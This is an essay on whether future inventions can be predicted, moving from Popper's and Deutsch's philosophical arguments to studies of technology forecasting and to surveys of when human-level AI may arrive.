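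He had earlier gone further in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), arguing that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts at a true social science are bound to fail. Morrison (1972) rejected this argument in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objecting that it would rule out scientific predictions of anything social. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre does allow modest predictions, and even says that people need to be able to plan and foresee some outcomes to live well.

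### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch follows Popper but separates prediction, which comes from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still explaining what it is meant to explain. Times Higher Education's review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* says that prophecy comes from an inability to imagine future knowledge.

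Walker asked Deutsch, in *Against Bayesianism*, why nobody can predict the future of civilisation, and Deutsch described someone in 1900 trying to forecast how the world would produce its energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could supply power, so the forecaster would have left nuclear energy out. Zender, in *The Unknowable Future*, adds that people in 1900 hadn't conceived of nuclear power, so they couldn't have considered it unlikely. This ignorance is deeper than not knowing tomorrow's weather, because we can at least list the kinds of weather there are.

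Deutsch still thinks that some things can be predicted. He accepts astronomers' predictions of the orbit of Mars, even though people might one day learn how to move the planet and decide to do so, because human life would have to change enormously before they could. The Earth's atmosphere is different because people already affect it. But he says that nobody can know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. So we have to use our best explanations to judge how far new knowledge is likely to interfere with a prediction, and we may be wrong.

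One of Deutsch's own examples shows how hard it is to tell which discoveries can be predicted. In *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, Jules Verne argued that there must be a continent at the South Pole because icebergs break off glaciers, glaciers form on land, and there are far more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North. According to Deutsch, nobody at the time knew whether Antarctica was land or frozen sea, and he admires the argument because it explains something instead of extending a pattern. But Verne also correctly predicted what explorers would later learn. Popper could reply that Verne already had the knowledge, because in Popper's view all knowledge is conjecture. If so, anyone who reasons well enough can know today some of what we will learn tomorrow, and we can't tell in advance how much.

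### Whether probabilities are allowed

Deutsch also objects to forecasts that offer odds instead of certainty. Zender quotes him as saying that if new knowledge will significantly affect how something turns out, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome". *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, a LessWrong forum discussion of a talk he gave in Oxford in March 2011, reports that he contrasted the future of humanity with Russian roulette. We know that a revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a one-in-six chance of firing because we know how revolvers work, whereas nobody knows how many chambers the future has or what is in them.

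He does accept probabilities that come from a good explanation. He told Walker that we can calculate the chance of an asteroid from the asteroid belt hitting the Earth in the next thousand years, but not the chance of one hitting us from another galaxy. He rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century because it has no such explanation behind it, unlike the same odds for the revolver, which come from the number of chambers.

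One of the forum's commenters answered Deutsch with a forced bet. Suppose you have to bet on some claim but may choose either side. If you bet that it is true and you are right, you win *p* pounds. If you bet that it is false and you are right, you win *q* pounds. As the organiser changes *p* and *q*, you will reach a point at which both sides look equally good:

probability × *p* = (1 − probability) × *q*, so probability = *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

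If you reach that point when *p* is 3 and *q* is 1, you are treating the claim as having a probability of one quarter. The commenter concluded that such bets can make anyone assign a probability to anything. This is true, but they would also force a number from someone who knew nothing about the subject, and that number might be worthless. We could find out only by checking many of that person's forecasts, to see whether about a quarter of the events they gave a probability of one quarter happened.

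Another commenter responded to Deutsch's claim that attempts to know the unknowable are biased towards pessimism. A forecaster who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it, for example by reserving some probability for a technical solution that nobody has thought of. This answers the complaint that forecasters forget about unimagined inventions, but they still need to decide how much probability to reserve, and Deutsch would say they have no way of knowing.

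Chess makes trouble for Deutsch's rule. We can be fairly sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing a single move of the game. Chess ratings even give a number. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a difference of 400 points this comes to about 0.91. Good players come up with new ideas during a game, so this is a well-tested estimate for something that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Deutsch could point to the word "significantly" and say that the new ideas in a chess game are small ones, but that would make his objection to probabilities a matter of degree. The more serious difference is that the ratings rest on a great many similar games, whereas people invent a particular thing only once.

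Deutsch's conclusion also needs an assumption beyond Popper's logic. Our inability to know tomorrow's ideas today prevents us from estimating how likely they are only if every legitimate probability has to come from an explanation of the underlying process. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without being able to explain each fire. Deutsch could answer that the insurer has good reasons to expect next year to resemble this one. That seems right, and it means that someone who forecasts inventions from past rates should be able to say why those rates will continue.

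### Whether Popper wins by definition

David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, thinks Popper's argument rests on a trick. People in the future will still know a great deal of what we know now, so in one sense we already have some of their knowledge. Popper excludes this by using "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later and don't know now. By that definition we don't have any of it, but the definition doesn't show that there will be any. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in a multiple-choice exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains such questions.

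Gordon is right that logic alone doesn't guarantee new knowledge. But Popper says only what follows if knowledge grows. We have plenty of evidence that it does, and Gordon himself would bet that things we don't yet know will influence history. His objection therefore weakens Popper's claim to have "strictly logical reasons" more than it weakens the conclusion. It has even less force against claim B when the invention needs an idea that nobody has, because then we have already assumed that something is missing.

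Step 1 has a similar weakness. Popper assumes that knowledge has influenced history and will continue to do so, which is a generalisation about how history works. He therefore relies on a weak form of the historicism he attacks, although only to show what we can't foresee.

Gordon also argues that Popper and the Marxists could both be right, since we might be unable to foresee all the important events of the future and still know that capitalism is doomed. The natural reply is that somebody may discover how to save it. In McDonough's example, capitalists read Marx, learn what is wrong with capitalism and change their practices in time to prevent the revolution, so Marx's own books help to make his prediction false. A Marxist would therefore need some reason to think that no new idea could save capitalism, and Popper's argument doesn't prove that such a reason is impossible to find.

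Popper thought his argument left room for some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that specific tax cuts, in a precisely described economy, will lead to growth of 2–3% over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. In a comment that Routledge quotes on its page for the book, the journalist Samuel Brittan went further than Popper and wrote that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

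### Content, existence, effects and date

A forecaster can predict what an invention will be, that it will exist, what its effects will be, or when it will arrive. The examples below are forecasts someone might have made before the wheel or the television was invented.

| What the forecast states | The wheel | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A disc that turns on an axle will carry loads | One beam will scan a scene and another will redraw it on a screen |
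| Existence | People will find a much easier way to move heavy loads | People will be able to watch distant events as they happen |
| Effects | Traders will carry more goods overland | Families will spend their evenings watching it |
| Date | It will happen within ten years | It will happen by 1930 |

Popper and MacIntyre are right that a forecaster can't predict the content of an invention without already having the idea. But an inventor can have part of an idea. In 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell Swinton suggested in a letter to *Nature* that a television system could use beams of cathode rays at both ends. He warned that the transmitter might require a photoelectric effect that nobody had discovered yet. He could therefore identify the gap quite precisely without being able to say what effect would fill it.

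The argument doesn't generally rule out predicting that an invention will exist. Gordon mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century foresaw television without understanding how to make a set. He doesn't pursue the example because he thinks he has a more direct refutation of Popper, but for inventions the example is the better objection. These people could describe television by what it would do. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* describes several other inventions this way, including trees that mature in a few years and a desalinator that uses very little energy. *Future Inventions* accepts Popper's argument but adds that our wants influence what we study and so what we later learn.

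Wanting something is not enough, however, as alchemists found when they tried for centuries to make gold from lead. The people who foresaw television had better evidence. The telephone already carried sound over long distances, and scientists had known since the 1870s that light changes how well selenium conducts electricity. Somebody in the Stone Age who was tired of dragging logs would have had little more than a wish. Some inventions also do things nobody has thought of wanting, so a forecaster can't even describe what they will do. He can still say that people will invent something surprising, but this is too vague to be much use.

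Physical laws also provide evidence, especially against an invention. We can predict that nobody will build a machine that does useful work for ever without a supply of energy, because it would violate the conservation of energy. We can conclude less from the absence of such a law. Deutsch told Walker that he knows of nothing in biology that limits the human lifespan, and that the processes that kill us are faults we could repair if we knew how. This suggests that a cure for ageing is possible, but people might never look for one or might fail to find it. He said that he can claim to expect such a cure if he means this as a personal conjecture. He takes a similar view of AGI.

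Popper originally had in mind the effects of inventions, which are often harder to predict than whether the inventions will exist. Deutsch continued his story about 1900 by supposing that somebody magically told the forecaster about nuclear power. The forecaster might then have predicted that by mid-century we would need much less fossil fuel, so carbon dioxide wouldn't build up in the atmosphere. He couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy. So even someone who knows what an invention will be, and roughly when it will arrive, can be wrong about its effects, because they also depend on other new ideas.

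The philosopher Charles Taylor gives another reason in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972). He argues that many human events are unpredictable because people's understanding of what they are doing partly defines the events. For example, whether an evening in front of the television counts as family life or as a way of avoiding it depends partly on what the family thinks it is doing, so an engineer can't settle the question by studying cathode rays.

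Some effects of an invention are easier to predict because they follow from its purpose. A cheap, efficient desalinator, for example, would provide fresh water to dry places near the sea, however it worked. Popper allowed this kind of conditional prediction.

Claim B is about the date, and Popper's argument proves less about dates than it seems to. We often know when we will learn something without knowing what we will learn. A government that holds a census knows roughly when it will learn the size of the population, because it already has a method and knows how long each step takes. Inventing something new includes at least one step that requires an idea nobody has had, and we do not know how long that step will take.

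Even then, the steps we know about can give us an earliest date. A drug for Alzheimer's disease that nobody has yet discovered will not be in pharmacies next month, because trials on patients take years. Claim B therefore needs a small qualification, since we can sometimes predict reliably that an invention will not arrive before a certain date, although we can't get a latest date in this way.

Deutsch told Walker that predicting people will solve a problem "within X years" is prophecy. But in the same interview he praised the book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which predicted that the country would collapse around then. He said its author had given explanatory arguments and was only five years out. By Deutsch's own standard, those arguments could support the prediction of a collapse but not its date, unless they also showed how quickly the system was failing. If explanations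 can support a date for a political collapse, they might sometimes support one for an invention too, once people understand enough of what is missing.

Without such an explanation, a forecaster could treat the missing idea as something with a chance *h* of turning up in any given year. If *h* stays the same, the chance that someone will have the idea within ten years is

1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰

This is about 10% if *h* is 1%, and about 65% if *h* is 10%. The calculation is consistent with Popper's argument, but it requires a value for *h*. To estimate *h*, we would need a record of how long people have taken to solve similar problems, and a reason to think that the new problem is comparable.

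## How well technology forecasts have done

To estimate how likely an invention is in a given year, a forecaster needs to know how earlier technology forecasts turned out. People who discuss this record usually quote the most famous mistakes.

### Atomic power, flight and fusion

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from splitting atoms were moonshine. Britain opened a nuclear power station 23 years later, and his remark became a standard example of a mistaken forecast by an expert.

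Reports of what he said differ. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable the Ashburton Guardian printed in New Zealand two days later, reports that he said experiments had disappointed people who hoped to release "the mighty energy of nature". One version of the speech limits his claim to the means and knowledge available at the time, which would make it correct. In another, he says we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

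The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends Rutherford. He was discussing reactions set off by protons from the accelerator that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had just built. It used far more energy than the reactions released, because it had to accelerate every proton and very few of them hit a nucleus. Backreaction compares this to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine. But Rutherford had good reason to avoid the word "ever". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the session, begins with how much physics had changed since the same association met in Leicester in 1907. Rutherford reminded his audience that Lord Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible at that earlier meeting.

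The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he thought of a way round the problem soon afterwards, while crossing a street. If an atom of some element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. The reaction would keep going without an accelerator, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

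Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this. He suspected beryllium, which didn't work, and the patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on heavy neutrons that nobody had detected. Like Campbell Swinton with television, he could say what the missing part had to do without knowing what it was. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938. Even then, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It. Fermi himself produced a chain reaction in 1942. That doesn't prove his estimate was bad, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

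Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. Their glider had just produced much less lift than the published figures had led them to expect. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested their own wing shapes and got better figures. American Heritage records that they made four powered flights on 17 December 1903, the longest lasting 59 seconds. By October 1905 they had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. Wilbur was one of the best-informed people in the world on flight, but, as Popper's argument implies, he couldn't have known in the summer of 1901 what he would learn that autumn.

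Forecasts of fusion power, by contrast, have been too optimistic. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the sun does. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. In 1976 American officials drew up plans in which the date depended on the budget, with a demonstration plant by about 1990 if the government spent as much as researchers could usefully absorb. The government spent far less, so the forecast was arguably never tested. There is still no fusion power station, though in December 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in. The lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid.

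These cases show that experts can be badly wrong in both directions, but not how often, because people remember the cases for the errors. Hardly anyone collects dismissals that proved correct. Suppose that over a century experts dismissed a thousand proposed technologies, predicting that none would work within twenty years, and were right about 970 of them. A writer who wanted a good story would choose from the other thirty.

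Famous successes have the same problem. A 1914 novel by H. G. Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, and the real discovery came in January 1934. Szilard read the book in 1932 and was impressed, but he took it for fiction. The novel also dated a war fought with atomic bombs to 1956. To call Wells a good forecaster, we would first have to score all his predictions, including the forgotten ones.

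### Forecasts of weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored predictions about ground warfare in 2020 that were published from 1990 to 2000. Their sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. After excluding anything too vague to check, they had 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". If a forecaster had said something would be possible provided research went well, they removed the condition, which made the test harder to pass.

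Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, each within his or her own fields. A statement was entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, one of these things had happened by 2020:

- Engineers had built the actual system and shown in tests that it worked.
- A company was offering it for sale.
- Somebody was using it, even as an experiment.

An entirely true statement scored 1, a false one 0, and a partly true one about 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to those who knew the field best. The 81 statements scored 0.76 on average, with 66 scoring at least 0.5 and 59 scoring more than 0.5. The paper appeared in 2018, so a few of the failed forecasts still had two years to come true.

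| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The three kinds that deal mainly with information averaged 0.87, and the four that deal with physical effects averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But part of it may come from how they compiled the list. The nine statements about weapons for targets in sight include two pairs of contradictory statements. For example, one forecaster said laser weapons would not be available on aircraft, while two others said a laser on an aircraft would be able to destroy another aircraft. Such pairs pull an average towards one half,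 however accurate the better forecast was.

Kott and Perconti report that Richard Albright, in a 2002 paper, checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in all other fields. Because he studied different forecasts from a different generation, his result makes it less likely that the gap in the Army study was due to chance.

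Kott and Perconti conclude that the long-term future of technology "is not unknowable", but their scoring rule tests dates only loosely. A 1995 forecast that a weapon will exist by 2020 counts as right whether the weapon arrives in 1997 or 2019. They also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues with a stricter rule. Each forecast named a year, and the event had to happen within a margin of 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would count only if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded about 38% of the time, and longer ones 14%. The two studies scored different forecasts, so we can't attribute the whole difference in their results to the rules. But claim B is about dates, so the 14% is more relevant to it.

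Forecasters' scores also need to be compared with what guessing would achieve. In a study that began in 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Tossing a coin for each would give nine right answers on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, though less than a reader might assume from the 72%. Nobody can work out a guesser's score for the Army forecasts, because they have no natural set of alternatives, and some were probably very likely to come true anyway.

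### Inventions and improvements

Most of the Army statements describe better versions or new combinations of things that already existed. American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs in the Vietnam War, so a laser-guided tank round needed hard engineering but no new principle. The same is true of a drone with a laser pointer for marking targets, or a mortar round that steers itself. Even laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, among the most ambitious ideas on the list, relied on physics that was already understood. Nothing on the list resembles Szilard's missing element. So 66 out of 81 is good evidence that informed people can foresee improvements, but very little evidence about whether they can foresee novel inventions.

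The count also leaves out every technology that nobody forecast. There are two different things we might want to know:

share of forecasts that came true = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

share of new technologies that someone foresaw = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Kott and Perconti measured only how accurate the forecasts were, not which technologies they missed. They call this omission a profound limitation and say that missing a technology is as serious for an army as expecting one that never comes. If Popper is right, the misses should include most of the inventions that needed an idea nobody had yet. A forecaster could therefore score 100% on Kott and Perconti's test without predicting any of these inventions.

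Albright thought forecasts about computers succeeded because computers and communications had already been getting steadily more capable and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend without knowing how engineers would keep it going. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are "far from obvious", but Albright's idea can be tested by applying the same simple rule to many technologies and measuring the errors.

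### Extending a cost curve

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They worked with the natural logarithm of the cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. In their simplest model the log cost *y* follows a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

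Here *μ* is the drift, the average change per year, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock whose typical size is *σ*. Shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, the model starts next year's forecast from the higher price and does not predict a return to the old trend line.

To make a forecast, take the log cost today, subtract the log cost *m* years ago and divide by *m*. This gives an estimate of the drift, which you then assume will continue for *τ* years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

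- New shocks will occur. Each has variance *σ*², so over *τ* years they contribute *τσ*².
- The estimate of the drift is itself a little off, because it averages only *m* past shocks. Its variance is *σ*²/*m*, and the same mistake repeats every year for *τ* years, which contributes *τ*²*σ*²/*m*.

Adding these and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the error:

*σ*√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

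For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond found that *σ* was about 0.15. With 20 years of past changes, the standard deviation of the forecast error five years ahead is 0.15 × √(5 + 25/20), or about 0.38. Twenty years ahead it is 0.15 × √(20 + 400/20), or about 0.95. Since these are logarithms, an error of one standard deviation puts the forecast out by a factor of about 1.5 at five years and about 2.6 at twenty.

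Solar panels got about 10% cheaper each year, so the central forecast is that in twenty years they will cost about 14% of today's price. The one-standard-deviation range is about 5% to 35%, with about a one-in-three chance that the true figure will fall outside it. This range is wide but still somewhat useful to a buyer planning a power station.

Other technologies change much more steadily or much more erratically. This table shows the same formula's results for four of them, again assuming 20 years of past changes.

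| Technology | Average yearly change in log cost | *σ* | Error at 5 years | Error at 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.52 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 2.08 | 5.25 |

The technologies that improve fastest tend to be the hardest to forecast. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this, but they suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

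They tested the model by hindcasting, or pretending to be at a past date and forecasting what is now known. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each using only the latest six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Their fuller formula, which allows for this, raises the solar figures to about 0.49 at five years and 1.28 at twenty, the latter a factor of 3.6.

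The test was easier than real forecasting would be. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full period of their data. A forecaster early in a technology's history doesn't know whether its costs will fall like that. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 they dropped, because in the United States it generally became more expensive. For several decades, experts' forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three.

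### Before there is anything to measure

The model requires today's cost and an earlier one. In 1933 nuclear electricity had no price, so there was no *y* to start from and no drift to estimate. In the formula, *τ*²/*m* grows without limit as *m* shrinks towards zero. In practice the method fails before *m* reaches zero, because a forecaster also has to estimate *σ* from the same few years. This multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is about 1.1 for 20 past changes and 3 for four. With three or fewer, the formula no longer applies.

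Data on the 53 other technologies don't supply the missing information. Farmer and Lafond pool them to learn how forecast errors grow, but each technology still needs its own drift, and the drifts range from almost nothing to more than 50% a year. More fundamentally, the model describes how the cost of an existing technology changes and has no term for the chance that a technology will come into existence.

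A trend can help date a new product if cost is the only obstacle. Suppose a solar-powered desalinator would pay for itself once panels cost half as much as they do now. If panel prices fall 10% a year, that will take about seven years, and the error formula gives a range around the date. In this case, the forecaster already knows what the machine is and how it works. Cheaper bicycle parts would not have helped the Wrights, because they lacked an understanding of wings and control.

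Sometimes people can measure progress towards an invention before it works. Fusion researchers track how close their experiments come to a reaction that sustains itself. This measure rose steeply from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, then barely moved for many years. A forecast made in 1995 by extending the trend would probably have given the wrong date, even though the data were sound and the line fitted them well. Forecasts of this kind also need an argument that no new obstacles lie between the present and the goal.

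Another approach is to split an invention into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this for AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, while granting that "predicting uninvented technology is hard". They give the first step, inventing the algorithms, a 60% probability and comment that no one knows how to do it. Splitting the problem up makes this guess easy to find and criticise, but they had no series of past data to calculate it from.

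### When the next jump will come

Even for products already on sale, a steady average can hide very uneven progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million electronic components in the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. For each capability, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked a frontier, roughly the level that only the best 1% of products reach. They counted a year's advance as substantial if the frontier improved by more than about 26% on its previous best.

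Progress in the 29 capabilities studied closely came mostly in short bursts with long waits between them. There were 63 episodes of advance, 49 of which lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, on average 79% of the improvement came in the first year.

They then tested whether anyone could have predicted the bursts. For 204 capabilities, they trained a statistical model on earlier years and used it to estimate the chance of a substantial advance in the following year. They repeated this for every year from 2005 to 2023. The basic version used four facts about the frontier's history, such as how long ago it had last advanced. The larger version added twenty facts about the market, including how manufacturers competed, how many products they sold and whether related capabilities were advancing.

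The extra information made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured accuracy by the chance that a model ranks a case where an advance happened above one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The larger model scored lower in 15 of the 19 years, by 0.042 on average. It also overestimated the chance of an advance. Advances followed in only 10.7% of the 122 cases where it gave a chance of 20% to 30%, and in 10% of the 40 cases where it gave 30% to 40%.

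The basic model did poorly too. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.0980, where lower is better. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or about 11%. Forecasting 11% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.0975, although nobody could have known that exact rate beforehand. M'Hamdi and Jeong also found no reliable evidence that an advance becomes more or less likely as the wait grows longer, once they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. This roughly fits each capability having a fixed chance of an advance each year, but they had only 109 complete waits to examine.

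This is consistent with Farmer and Lafond. In a random walk with drift, a forecaster can know the average rate of change quite well but not which years will bring the large changes. A manufacturer might reasonably expect much better memory chips in fifteen years but be unable to say whether next year's will be any better.

It also doesn't prove that the jumps were unpredictable. The catalogues don't record sales figures, research budgets or what engineers were working on, and an engineer inside one of the companies would probably have made better predictions, at least for the next year or two. The earliest versions of the model also learned from as few as 55 cases, which is very few for 24 predictors, so coincidences could easily look like patterns. The results cover only established products, because the study included a capability only if it had at least eight years of data with 40 or more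 products in each year.

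## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists some of the best-known predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the same year that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before the end of the century. In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010.

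Whoever compiled this list was looking for failures, so it has the same bias as the famous examples of mistakes about flight and fusion. It also doesn't show which forecasters were good. If human-level AI still doesn't exist, every forecast whose date has passed was wrong, while a forecast made in 1970 for 2035 may turn out to be very accurate.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a less selective list. Two researchers searched the literature for them and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and he made no adjustment when the predicted machine was slightly below or far above the human level.

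The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other amateurs. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. If forecasters were tracking real progress, their estimates of the time remaining should shrink by about a year every year, but they seem to have kept predicting AI in about twenty years, regardless of when they were asked. One common explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong during their career.

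Armstrong and Sotala had expected the experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task many times and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody who has tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive has had such practice.

Another popular explanation is wishful thinking. Pattie Maes of MIT looked for people who had publicly predicted that we would upload our minds into computers and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people expect an exciting technology just in time to benefit from it themselves. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept Maes's data.

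For 55 of the predictions they collected, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of that point. AI Impacts tested the law by comparing forecasters' ages with how many years away they thought AI was. If everyone expected AI in the year of their own death, a 30-year-old might say fifty years and a 70-year-old fifteen, and the correlation would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017. The law therefore seems to be false for human-level AI, though AI Impacts thinks it may hold for mind uploading, which would save the forecaster's life more directly.

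Armstrong and Sotala's study has weaknesses. One man decided which year to assign to each prediction, and he put predictions about very different kinds of machine on the same scale. Predictions whose dates had not yet passed resembled the failed ones, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because a prediction of "twenty years" made in 1960 was wrong, while one made in 2010 could still have been right.

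### Recent forecasts

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. He had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on political questions, were further off than AI experts. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd says anyone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

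Well-known figures do worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of the five forecasts it has settled came true: that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the ledger covers only the "loudest" predictions, and five is a very small sample.

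Most of Todd's examples are about improvements to existing systems, whose past scores could be extrapolated. He attributes his own errors partly to doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. One exception is a forecast from December 2024, when more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, while Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's argument about the Navier–Stokes equations survives checking, AI solved such a problem in 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median estimate. Popper would not have been surprised that experts misjudged when someone would have an idea, but an error in this direction would be a reason not to assume that unpredictable advances are a long way off.

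### What the current dates refer to

The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

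The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, though people often quote it as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Someone who gave both median answers, an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

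From 2026, the year 2050 is 24 years away, which is within Armstrong and Sotala's suspicious range of 16 to 25 years. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports that 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was also 24 years ahead. This could be a coincidence. A similar survey a year earlier produced a date of 2060, 38 years ahead, so researchers don't always predict about twenty years.

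Forecasts in the 2023 survey also depended heavily on the question. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could automate every occupation by 2116, which is 69 years later than their 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do all of them better than people should be able to do the whole job. The researchers may have been thinking of laws, customs or robot hardware, although the question was about technical feasibility. It is at least as likely that many of them had no settled view and reacted to the wording.

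Hassabis's estimate of the time left until human-level AI has shrunk by much more than the time that has passed. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he gave five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May, and two to three years in October. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) adds that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, so each new date may not be a pure estimate.

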